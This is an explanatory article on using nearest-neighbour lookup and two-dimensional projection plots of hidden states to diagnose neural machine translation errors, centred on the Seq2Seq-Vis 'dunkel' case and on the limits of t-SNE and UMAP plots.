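# Nearest-neighbour lookup and projection plots as error analysis in neural machine translation

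## Translation models, their hidden states and two ways of inspecting them

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to translate text from one language into another. The network learns from very many sentences paired with human translations, not from hand-written grammar rules or a dictionary, and it stores what it learns as numbers. While it translates, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each word, and the words of the translation depend on these vectors. When a translation is wrong, researchers often look to the vectors for an explanation. Some list the stored examples whose vectors are closest to the one in question. Others project a large collection of vectors onto a two-dimensional plot and look for patterns. Both methods are easy to apply and produce results a person can read, but it is harder to say how much they explain.

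*SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a visual debugging tool, describes a German-to-English system that was given the sentence *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird*. A correct translation would be *The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets*. The system produced *The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets*, which is fluent but leaves out the darkness. An engineer might inspect the system's hidden states hoping to find where it lost *dunkel* ("dark"). The vector for *dunkel* may have carried the wrong information from the start. Or the vector may have been fine, but the part of the network that produces English made no use of it, or *dark* came a close second to another word. Each of these faults would need a different repair, even though the output would look the same.

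### From a source sentence to a translation

The system in the example is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder produces the translation. Strobelt and colleagues divide translation into five stages: encoding, decoding, attention, prediction and search.

The software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a starting vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The encoder turns these starting vectors into hidden states. A hidden state is the vector the network computes for one token in its context, so the English word *light* has one starting vector but different hidden states in *a light suitcase* and *a light in the window*. A hidden state typically consists of several hundred numbers or more, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

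The decoder produces the translation from left to right, one token at a time. At each step it computes its own hidden state from the tokens it has already produced. Attention then links this decoder state to the source sentence. In the version that Strobelt and colleagues describe, the network scores how well the decoder state matches each encoder state and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each encoder state by its weight and adds up the results to get the context vector. For example, if a source sentence had two tokens, with encoder states (2, 0) and (0, 4) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the context vector would be (1.5, 1).

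The network uses the decoder state and the context vector to compute a probability for every token in the target vocabulary. The system picks a token, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats this until it picks a special token that ends the sentence.

Picking the most probable token at every step can miss the most probable translation. Suppose *an* has a probability of 0.5 and *a* has 0.4, but the noun that fits the sentence begins with a consonant. After *an*, the best next word might have a probability of 0.3, which gives the pair 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After *a*, the right noun might have 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends all of them and keeps only the best few, and the number it keeps is the width of the beam. A beam of width two would find the better pair here, while a beam of width one would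 keep only *an* and miss it. With any fixed width, the search may still drop the start of the best translation.

An engineer can read much of the translation process directly. Each attention weight corresponds to a source word, each output probability corresponds to a target word, and the record of a beam search is a tree of words. Hidden states can't be read this way because they are only numbers, with no words attached. Neighbour lookup and projection plots are attempts to make those numbers readable.

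Encoders come in two main designs. A recurrent encoder reads the sentence in order, combining each token's vector with the state it computed for the previous token. Information about the first word therefore goes through nine updates to reach the tenth. Many systems add a second pass that runs backwards from the end, so that each state also reflects the words that follow. A transformer encoder handles all positions at once. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of all the source tokens, so the first word can affect the tenth in a single step. A transformer has several such layers and produces one hidden state per token in each, so anyone who reports on a word's hidden state has to specify the layer.

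WMT is a yearly conference at which translation systems compete on common test texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 entries in 2025 used large language models and that the best system overall was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most large language models have no separate encoder. One network takes in the source text and continues it with the translation. It still computes hidden states for every token, so both methods of inspection can be applied to it, though much of the published work using these methods concerns encoder-decoder systems.

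### How researchers score a translation

Many experiments on hidden states report results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU measures the fraction of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, usually over a whole test set, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

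The mistranslation above shows how crude this is for studying errors. Leaving punctuation aside, seven of the system's ten words match the reference, and so do four of its nine two-word sequences. Two of the unmatched words, *journey* and *begins*, come from a slip from plural to singular that hardly matters, while the slip that removed the darkness accounts for only one, *to*.

Larger comparisons give similar results. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints results from the 2026 WMT evaluation task for spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts word pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human judges, spBLEU reached 0.885 for comparisons of whole systems but only 0.566 for individual passages. An automatic judge built on the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924 and 0.736. Scores of this type also depend on the quality of the reference, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and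 Kim, 2026) found that human references did not come first in any of the three language pairs in which WMT's annotators marked individual errors in 2024. A rise in BLEU after a change to a system is decent evidence that the output as a whole moved closer to the references, but poor evidence about which errors went away.

### Looking up nearest neighbours

Neighbour lookup starts with a corpus, often part of the system's training data. The researcher runs every sentence through the trained model and saves each hidden state with the sentence it came from, its translation and the position of the token. The result is a searchable collection called a datastore. Strobelt and colleagues built theirs from 50,000 training sentences. At twenty tokens a sentence, that would make a million encoder states and a similar number of decoder states.

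The researcher then runs the puzzling sentence through the same model and extracts the state of interest, say the encoder state for *dunkel*, as the query. A search program compares it with the stored states and returns the k best matches, its nearest neighbours. Strobelt and colleagues set k at twenty, so the researcher reads twenty sentences, each with one word highlighted. If the highlighted words are mostly other uses of *dunkel*, the encoder has placed this occurrence close to the others. Unrelated words would make the encoder the first possible cause to investigate.

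The decoder computes each state to predict the next word, so the informative word in each sentence returned for a decoder state is often the one after the highlighted position.

A list of nearest neighbours can look more conclusive than it is. The search returns twenty neighbours even if none of them is close. It can return only what the researcher stored, so a different sample of the corpus can give a different list. The result also depends on the definition of "nearest", and researchers use at least three.

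The dot product of two vectors multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products, so for (a, b) and (c, d) it is ac + bd. A larger value counts as a better match. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, where the length of (a, b) is the square root of a² + b². It depends only on direction and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, the square root of (a − c)² + (b − d)², and a smaller value counts as a better match. With more than two numbers per vector, the formulas gain more terms.

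Take the query (1, 1) and a datastore that holds only three vectors:

| Stored vector | Dot product (higher is nearer) | Cosine similarity (higher is nearer) | Euclidean distance (lower is nearer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 8 | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour. The dot product ranks (8, 0) first because it is very long, even though it points 45 degrees away from the query. Cosine similarity ranks (3, 3) first because it points in the same direction as the query, even though it is three times as long. Euclidean distance ranks (1, 0.5) first because it is close by. All three results are valid, since each measure defines similarity differently. If all the stored vectors have the same length, the three measures rank them identically.

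Hidden states generally differ in length, so the choice of similarity measure can change which sentences the engineer sees. Strobelt and colleagues' tool looks up neighbours by dot product, so an unusually long stored vector can appear in the neighbour lists of many queries whose direction it only roughly shares. A claim that two states are "close" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

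### Flattening the vectors into a plot

A neighbour list shows the states closest to a single state. To see many states at once, researchers use a projection, which plots each high-dimensional vector as a point in two or three dimensions. They usually colour the points by a known property, such as the language of the sentence, and look for groups, gaps and outliers. Strobelt and colleagues plot the states of one sentence together with all their neighbours and join the sentence's states with a line, so the viewer can follow the sentence from word to word.

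*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the three projection methods used for most such plots. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and uses the positions along these two directions as coordinates. Points that lie far apart in a plain PCA plot are at least that far apart in the original space, but points that differ only in the discarded directions land on top of each other.

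t-SNE moves points around in the plane so that close neighbours in the original space remain neighbours in the plot as far as possible. It does not try to preserve large distances, and different starting positions can produce different plots.

UMAP serves much the same purpose as t-SNE but pulls neighbours together more strongly. Its plots tend to show tighter and more sharply separated clusters.

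A lookup compares vectors in all their dimensions, while a plot shows them projected onto two, so a state's nearest dot on the page may not be its nearest neighbour in the model. De Bodt and colleagues defend such plots against critics who liken them to tea leaves, but mainly as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means. That seems right for translation errors too. A strange cluster is weak evidence of what the model has learned, but it is a good reason to read the sentences behind it.

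### Three kinds of claim

People draw quite different conclusions from neighbours and plots, and the lost *dunkel* supplies an example of each.

A descriptive claim is about where the states lie. For example, Strobelt and colleagues found that most neighbours of the encoder state for *dunkel* came from similar uses of the word in the training data. Anyone with the model, the datastore and the measure can check this by repeating the search. The finding makes it less likely that the encoder misrepresented *dunkel*, but does not rule it out, because a state can resemble other *dunkel* states overall and still differ from them in a way that affects the decoder.

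A predictive claim is that closeness forecasts an output or an error. When Strobelt and colleagues looked up the decoder state at *gets*, the neighbouring sentences tended to continue with *dark*, *darker* or *darkness*. Someone who treated the neighbours as a forecast would have expected *dark* as the next word, but the system produced *to*. A single case can neither refute nor establish the general claim. To test it, a researcher has to make the forecast for many sentences, count the correct forecasts, and compare the result with that of a simpler method.

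A stronger, causal claim is that changing one thing changes the output. Strobelt and colleagues forced the system to put *dark* where it had put *to*, and the rest of the translation came out correctly. So the choice of word at that step affected whether the network finished the sentence correctly. But they changed an output word and not the encoder state for *dunkel*, so the experiment is no evidence that the position of that state, or its neighbours in the datastore, affected the translation.

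These claims are easy to confuse. If states with odd neighbours turned out to go with bad translations, the neighbours would be useful for flagging errors, but they might play no part in causing those errors. A rare word could cause both the odd neighbours and the bad translation, and moving the state closer to more typical ones might then not fix the translation.

It therefore makes sense to consider each kind of evidence separately. Case studies can suggest where a particular error arose, and mathematical results show limits on what any plot can preserve. Published plots and corpus-wide counts both describe the hidden states, but only the counts show how often a description holds. Predictive claims require comparing distances with actual errors, and causal claims require changing the data, the prediction or the hidden state and checking what the system then outputs.

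## Case studies with interactive debugging tools

The *dunkel* sentence is the main demonstration of Seq2Seq-Vis, an interactive program that Strobelt and colleagues built to help developers trace a bad translation to the stage where it went wrong. The program combines neighbour lookup and projection plots with displays of attention, word probabilities and beam search, and lets the user change some of these and see the result. Its published cases are therefore useful for judging how much of a diagnosis comes from the neighbours rather than from other evidence.

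### From LSTMVis to Seq2Seq-Vis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a forerunner of Seq2Seq-Vis for recurrent networks. The user selects a phrase in a text and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the hidden-state dimensions whose values stay above that threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a corpus for other passages where the same dimensions stay above the threshold, and lists the fifty best matches. In a language model of newspaper text, the phrase *a very marked improvement* matched only other noun phrases, which suggested that the network's states distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases.

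Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool can only provide clues about such a hypothesis, not confirm or deny it, so they checked this one separately. They computed the above-or-below pattern for every noun phrase and verb phrase of more than one word in an annotated collection, projected the patterns with PCA, and found that the two types separated. Plots were less useful as a starting point. The team had tried overviews of whole datasets, including projections of hidden states, but found few interpretable patterns in them.

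Seq2Seq-Vis covers all five stages of translation. The upper half of its screen shows the stages a person can read directly. Lines join source words to target words and thicken with attention weight, bars show the most probable words at each step, and a tree shows the partial translations that beam search kept.

The lower half shows the hidden states through lists of twenty neighbours and a plot that draws a sentence as a path. In the lists, the user can move the highlight one word forwards or backwards. The plot uses t-SNE or multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve the order of the distances. A neighbour shared by several states gets a larger dot.

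The user can also intervene by swapping a source word for one with a similar starting vector, moving attention from one source word to another, or using forced decoding (also known as prefix decoding). In forced decoding, the user fixes the first few words of the output, and beam search continues from them as if the decoder had produced them. The network's weights stay the same, so any difference in the rest of the output is due to the words the user fixed.

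Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a system that shortens news sentences, with an input about a Russian minister's call for a joint front against terrorism. When they replaced *for* with *on* in the summary, the system added *world leaders*, which kept the sentence grammatical. Different forced choices gave summaries of five to thirteen words. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023), a paper on similar displays for language models, traces the idea of editing a search tree to a 2017 translation tool by Lee and colleagues. Seq2Seq-Vis added the connection to hidden states and their neighbours.

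### The *dunkel* case, stage by stage

*Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the tool, sorts translation errors into three types. In a representation error, the encoder or decoder misrepresents a word in its context. In an alignment error, attention goes to the wrong source word. In a decoding error, the network gives the wrong words high probabilities, or beam search discards the right translation. The analyst in the *dunkel* case looks for each type in turn.

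The encoder state for *dunkel* had mostly sensible neighbours. Strobelt and colleagues attributed the few odd ones, such as the fragment *db*, to flaws in the training data. The analyst concluded that the encoder had worked.

The decoder states at *gets* and *streets* were close together in the plot and shared neighbours. Forms of *dark* came next in the neighbouring sentences, which supported *dark* at both points. English allows *dark* in either place (*when it gets dark in the streets* or, less naturally, *when it gets to the streets turning dark*), so the analyst also ruled out the decoder as the source of the error.

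Attention was easier to check because the program displays the weights. At the step after *gets*, a thick line led to *dunkel*, so the network was attending to the right source word when it should have produced *dark*.

The list of probable words at that step showed *to* only slightly ahead of *dark*. Beam search is partly meant to recover from such near ties, but *dark* appeared nowhere in the search tree. The analyst therefore blamed the search, specifically a beam too narrow to keep *dark*. Finally, the analyst forced *dark* into the translation with a single click on the word in the list, and the test succeeded.

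The evidence for these conclusions varies in strength. The analyst ruled out the encoder and the decoder as sources of the error because their lists of neighbours looked sensible, but had no rule for what would count as a bad list and did not compare these lists with those for words the system had translated correctly. The attention weights, probabilities and search tree are direct records of what the software computed, though their meaning is not always clear. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *ConceptViz*, a paper on a more recent tool, that researchers still disagree about whether attention weights are reliable explanations. The analyst intervened in the translation only by forcing the word *dark*.

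The neighbours at *gets* were also more one-sided than the network's own prediction, which was nearly a tie, and they could not explain why *to* scored higher. The lookup used only the decoder state, while the network predicts from both the decoder state and the context vector.

The narrow beam is a plausible cause of the error, but an example with invented numbers shows why the evidence for this is incomplete. Suppose a beam of width two holds one partial translation ending in *gets*, with probability 0.010, and a differently worded one with probability 0.009. The first can continue with *to* (0.30) or *dark* (0.29), and the second has a next word with probability 0.40. The three candidates then score 0.0030, 0.0029 and 0.0036, so a beam of two drops *dark*, which a beam of three would keep.

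But the translation with *dark* also has to be more probable once the sentence is complete. Suppose, ignoring the differently worded candidate, that the remaining words have a probability of 0.5 after *dark* and 0.4 after *to*. The total is then 0.00145 with *dark* and 0.00120 with *to*. If those two probabilities are swapped, the total is 0.00150 with *to* and 0.00116 with *dark*, and a wider beam still returns the wrong translation. Strobelt and colleagues assume that the sentence with *dark* was more probable overall, but they report neither the two totals nor a rerun with a wider beam. Forcing *dark* can't settle the matter, because the search no longer chooses between the two words.

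Other work gives their suspicion general support. Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017) point out in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* that beam search discards candidates whose scores are close to the best, and that a larger beam can prevent this but slows decoding. But widening the beam for every sentence might do more harm than good. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes a "beam search curse", in which translations often get worse once the beam grows past a certain size, and gives four to ten as the usual range.

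In *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation*, Munz, Väth and colleagues (2021) report that their system translated the one-word heading *Beispiele* ("examples") as *Examples* twice over. The alternatives in the search tree also repeated the word. When they reran the translation with the beam width raised to four, the correct translation appeared in the tree, but the user still had to select it.

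### An unknown word, two months, a verb and a loop

One of the shorter cases in the Seq2Seq-Vis paper is a sentence to be translated into German that contains the word *seq2seq*, which was missing from the system's vocabulary. Attention linked the word to the right place in the output, and the neighbours of its encoder state were other unknown words. The diagnosis is correct, but a vocabulary check would have found the same fault. Systems with a fixed list of whole words usually replace every unlisted word with the same placeholder, so unknown words start with identical vectors and it is unsurprising that their encoder states are close.

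The date converter is a toy system that reads dates letter by letter and rewrites them in a standard numerical format. Strobelt and colleagues compared how it handled *March 21, 2000* and *May 21, 2000*. When the system produced the month, attention focused on *r* and *c* in the first date and on *y* in the second, letters that distinguish the two months. The paths of the encoder states ran close together and diverged at *r* and *c*. The neighbours of the state at *a* in *May* were split almost equally between *May* and *March*, which the researchers interpret as the model preserving its uncertainty about the month.

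That interpretation is reasonable, but the result may be less informative than it looks. If an encoder reads only from left to right, it computes the same state after *Ma* whichever month follows, as long as the preceding text is the same. The neighbours must then include a mix of months, in proportions that depend on how often each month occurs in the stored data. The case is convincing evidence that the lookup works on a problem with a known answer, but it provides little evidence of how well a neighbour list would perform when the answer is unknown.

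A larger German-to-English system, trained on almost four million sentence pairs, provided an example with no error. The German sentence has *er* ("he") near the start of a clause and the verb *gesprochen* ("spoken") at the end, whereas English needs the two words together. While producing *he*, the system already placed some attention on *gesprochen*. The decoder states for *he* and *spoke* were close together in the plot, and the neighbours of the state at *he* were often followed by a form of *speak*. Unlike in the *dunkel* case, the neighbours matched what the system did next.

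The last example is an undertrained English-to-German system that produced *in Stuttgart in Stuttgart*. The plot showed the decoder states moving back and forth within a small region before leaving it. This makes the loop easy to see, but the repetition was already visible in the text. The plot does not show whether the repeated words caused the states to return to the region or the reverse. Strobelt and colleagues suggest forced decoding as a short-term way out of the loop and leave how to prevent it as an open problem.

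### How much the cases can support

Strobelt and colleagues reasonably chose these cases to show what the program can do, but that limits what readers can conclude about its reliability. They don't report how many errors an analyst tried and failed to diagnose, and the analyst seems to be illustrative rather than a real developer whose session they recorded. Three of the six cases (the summary, the dates and *he spoke*) involve no error, and two others (*seq2seq* and *Stuttgart*) involve faults that are easy to spot without hidden states. Neighbours helped to narrow down an error of unknown origin only in the *dunkel* case.

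Even there, the value of the neighbours depends on how often the lists look sensible for mistranslated words compared with correctly translated ones, which nobody reported. If the lists looked sensible for 95 per cent of correctly translated words and 90 per cent of mistranslated ones, a sensible list would be almost worthless as evidence that the encoder had done its job. If the second figure were 20 per cent, the same list would be strong evidence. To find out, a researcher would need to collect many errors with known causes and have someone judge the lists without knowing which words the system had got wrong.

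Strobelt and colleagues report adoption figures rather than a controlled trial. Two months after release, the project had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. Such figures measure interest, and the longer record for LSTMVis suggests that they are a poor measure of use. Its website had about 19,500 page views after 300 days, but only 10 per cent of visitors tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video.

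The designers also tried adding a small chart for each word that showed how close its nearest neighbours were. They removed it because it varied little from word to word and did not help anyone form hypotheses. This was sensible given the crowded screen, but it left users without an obvious warning when all twenty neighbours were far away. If closeness really did vary little, detecting errors from distance alone would probably work poorly too, at least in the systems they tested.

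Strobelt and colleagues describe similar training sentences as a proxy for whatever influenced a decision, not as proof of it. They write that developers would ideally understand and trust their systems, but that this goal is currently out of reach. A stored sentence can be close to a state without having shaped it, and testing for influence would mean removing the sentence from the training data. The researchers' *dunkel* session ends with a likely cause, a local fix and an entry in a list of known bugs, but leaves a general repair for later.

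In the *dunkel* case, Seq2Seq-Vis worked rather well as a way to form and test hypotheses. The analyst moved from a vague complaint about a missing word to a specific suspicion, and tested part of it with one click. Trying a wider beam, another easy test, would have done much to settle the rest. But the conclusion went beyond what had been tested, and a tool that makes plausible explanations easy to assemble will sometimes encourage this.

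### User studies of similar tools

Few studies look at how people use such tools, and few of those concern translation errors. The best comparison is *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2019), which presents a tool for comparing two sets of vectors for the same words or other objects. For each word, the tool counts the nearest neighbours the two sets share. It then puts the words whose neighbours changed most and least at the top of the screen.

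Before designing the tool, its developers interviewed 13 people who worked with vector representations, four of them on machine translation projects. Eleven compared the neighbours of selected items. Many worried that their selection was unprincipled, and some feared that other researchers would see it as cherry-picking. Several distrusted t-SNE because its results vary with the settings and the random start, and one said, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE."

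Boggust and colleagues then asked 15 people with experience of such vectors to compare word vectors from English books of 1800–1810 with those from 1990–2000. Each participant spent half the session with the tool and half in a programming notebook with code for plots and neighbour lists, and the order was random. An "insight" was any meaningful similarity or difference a participant pointed out, such as the change in meaning of *gay*. A "theory" was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to look at the original data to understand it.

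| Average per participant | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |

All three differences were large and statistically significant, and they seem to come from how participants found words to examine. In the notebook, nine participants thought of words that might have changed and looked up their neighbours, so they mostly found changes they already expected. The tool ranked every word, which put unexpected changes at the top. Seq2Seq-Vis has no such ranking, since its user starts from a sentence and chooses which states to examine. However, the study counted insights without scoring whether they were correct, and the task did not involve explaining why a model made a mistake.

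Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) present *Emblaze*, a tool that animates how points move between several projections and suggests groups whose neighbours change. They first interviewed nine specialists. All nine had used projections, but several doubted that a tidy plot meant a good model. The specialists viewed neighbour lists more favourably, and one called them "the most important tool we have", though some who worked with large models found them too slow for anything beyond producing examples.

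Three machine-learning researchers then tried Emblaze on their own data for two to two and a half hours each, thinking aloud. One compared settings of a projection method on data about wines. Another compared five projections of 1,500 breast X-ray patches, each from a different random start, and saw that a patch labelled as a lesion was among the normal patches in four of the five plots. The researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong and the model right. The third compared four models of a network of everyday facts. In the original model, phrases such as *blue umbrella* were close to the names of colours. In a retrained version, those phrases had moved away from the colours, and *bagpipe* and *piccolo* were now near the other musical instruments.

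These discoveries are believable, and finding the mislabelled X-ray is similar to debugging. All three participants expected the tool to help in their work, but all found one of its main displays confusing at first. Sivaraman and colleagues say that the sessions are not a comprehensive evaluation and that the participants had no baseline for comparison.

Munz and colleagues' tool helps people find and correct errors in long machine-translated documents. It displays attention and the search tree and uses forced decoding for corrections, but it has no neighbour lookup for hidden states. Eleven volunteers from the researchers' university, six of them experts in visualization and five in language processing, explored a machine-translated German Wikipedia article on self-driving cars and filled in a questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool's effectiveness at 5.6 for long documents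 and 4.5 for short ones. They rated the search tree at 5.6 for effectiveness and 4.5 for ease of interaction, with individual interaction ratings ranging from 1 to 7.

The volunteers did not translate anything with another method for comparison, and the researchers leave such a test to future work. A later version of the paper, Munz, Väth and colleagues' *Visualization-based improvement of neural machine translation* (2022), adds computer-based experiments in which the approach improved translations of specialized documents and reduced the effort of correcting them. These results are useful evidence that the tool helps with correction, but they don't show whether people who look at hidden states diagnose errors more accurately than people who don't.

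### Newer tools for language models

Recent tools are mostly designed to make a single hidden state readable without a list of training sentences. *ConceptViz*, for example, uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. For the small language model Gemma 2 2B, they turn a state of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 possible features. The user enters a concept, finds related features on a two-dimensional map, checks which words activate them, and then strengthens or weakens a feature to see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues include the final step because a correlation between a feature and a concept does not establish causation.

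Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such features, offers similar checks. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that existing tools of this kind do not guide users of a text classifier to the features that matter for its task or show how those features relate to its predictions. The same criticism would apply to translation, since a readable feature may have nothing to do with the error being investigated.

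Other researchers train or use models to do the interpreting. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to describe internal features in words. As a baseline, it uses nearest-neighbour lookup, which copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) inserts a hidden state into a drawing request so that a model that can generate images draws it.

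The closest recent counterpart to the *dunkel* case is in Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues' *InTraVisTo* (2025). Their tool rescales a hidden state, takes its dot product with a vector for every token in the model's vocabulary, and displays the highest-scoring token. This is also a nearest-neighbour lookup, but it searches the vocabulary instead of states from training sentences.

Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct, a small language model, to write 13843234 backwards. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position of the first wrong digit, the debugging tool found an 8 in the output of one component near the top of the network, although the model produced a 3. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit and then failed to pass it on.

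To test this, they went a step further than forcing an output word and edited the hidden state. For a state *h* and unit vectors *a* and *b* for the old and new tokens, the edited state is *h* + (*h* · *a*)(*b* − *a*). This removes the part of *h* in the direction of the old token and adds the same amount in the direction of the new one. For example, with *h* = (3, 1), *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), the result is (0, 4). When they replaced 3 with 8 in this way, the model output 432348313. The two digits were now in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end, where it had previously stopped.

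The experiment is better causal evidence than a list of neighbours because changing a hidden state changed the output. But getting the model to write an 8 by inserting an 8 does not explain why it wrote a 3 before. Brunello and colleagues think the extra digit appeared because the network would not have produced the inserted vector at that layer itself, so the edit may have disturbed later tokens through attention. They report only this one repair and no user study so, as with Seq2Seq-Vis, it is unclear how often such a diagnosis would succeed.

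## What a two-dimensional projection can and cannot preserve

In the *dunkel* case, two decoder states sat close together in the plot, and the analyst took this as a sign that the network was about to produce a similar word at both points. That inference is safe only if nearby dots represent nearby states. This cannot hold for every pair when vectors with hundreds of dimensions are projected onto a plane, so each projection method preserves some relationships and distorts others. Which ones it distorts depends on how it places the points.

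### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

The explained variance of a PCA plot is the share of the total variance that lies along its two plotted directions. The average squared distance between two points is about twice the total variance, so a plot that explains 6.6 per cent of the variance keeps only 6.6 per cent of the average squared distance.

De Bodt and colleagues got exactly that figure for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The figure was 49.1 per cent for 23,800 mouse brain cells, whose data had already been reduced to 50 dimensions.

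Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation by which t-SNE favours close neighbours. For each point *i*, the software converts the distance *d* to every other point *j* into an affinity:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except *i*, so the affinities of *i* add up to 1. They behave like the probabilities of choosing each other point as a neighbour of *i*. The number σᵢ controls how fast affinity falls with distance.

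The user doesn't choose σᵢ directly. Instead, the user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the software finds the σᵢ that produces it. Perplexity is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the affinities. A point with equal affinity to thirty others and none to the rest has a perplexity of 30. Points in crowded regions therefore get a small σᵢ and isolated points a large one, which already removes most of the information about density. The software then averages the two directions, with *n* as the number of points:

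pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) ÷ 2n

The dots in the plot have affinities too. If *e* is the distance between two dots, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ ÷ Σₖₗ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different dots. This formula falls off more slowly than the exponential, so points that are only moderately far apart can move well away from each other instead of crowding into the middle.

Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). A pair with a large *p* and a small *q* adds a lot to this sum, so t-SNE heavily penalises drawing close neighbours far apart. It penalises drawing distant points close together much less. The software improves the layout in small steps until no small step helps, so the final layout depends on the starting positions.

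UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, fifteen by default, then looks for a layout that matches it. De Bodt and colleagues describe both UMAP and t-SNE as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. The attraction is stronger in UMAP, and the other differences between the methods, such as how they weight the links, seem to matter little. The tighter clusters in a UMAP plot are therefore largely a product of the method, and they are poor evidence that the data are more clustered than a t-SNE plot suggests.

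### The same plot from very different data

Suppose a datastore holds four hidden states, two for *dunkel* and two for *Reisen*. Each state is at distance 1 from the other state of its word and at distance 3 from both states of the other word. The affinity formula squares these distances, so if 2σ² is 4, its terms are exp(−1/4) = 0.779 for the nearest neighbour and exp(−9/4) = 0.105 for each of the others. Dividing by their total gives affinities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

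Now add 99 to every squared distance. The squared distances become 100 and 108, and the distances 10 and 10.39. The states of different words used to be three times as far apart as states of the same word, and now they are only 1.04 times as far apart. But the affinities have not changed. For any constant *C*,

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and the factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in every term above and below the division sign, so it cancels. The perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the same σ still fits. t-SNE uses nothing else about the data, and from the same starting positions it must produce the same plot.

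Four points are few enough to work out the best plot by hand. The affinities match exactly when the two dots for each word coincide and the two words are about 2.53 units apart. A reader would see two perfectly compact clusters in both cases.

The silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct clusters are, shows how misleading this is. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all points. It is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for barely distinct ones. The first set of states scores (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 and the second scores 0.04, but the plot of either set scores 1.

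Adding 99 to every squared distance is the same as giving each state an extra coordinate of its own, with a value of about 7.04, where all the other states have zero. Any two states then differ by about 7.04 in two additional coordinates, and each of these adds 49.5 to their squared distance. The constant therefore acts like noise specific to each state, and t-SNE filters it out. Bergam and colleagues accept that this filtering can be useful. It becomes a problem when the individual differences are real and the reader wants to know how large they are compared with the differences between clusters.

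Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset divided into clusters, there is another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a lower silhouette score. The lower score can be any chosen fraction of the original, however small. They also show that a single plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from datasets with any score between 0 and 1. A reader therefore cannot tell from the plot how strong the clusters in the data are.

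Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this on measurements of 2,638 single cells in 50 dimensions. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and constructed an "impostor" dataset with the resulting distances. This left all the points almost equally far apart. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor were far weaker. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, but put them in different places. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many analysts do, breaks the exact equality, but Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets with similar plots and very different cluster strengths.

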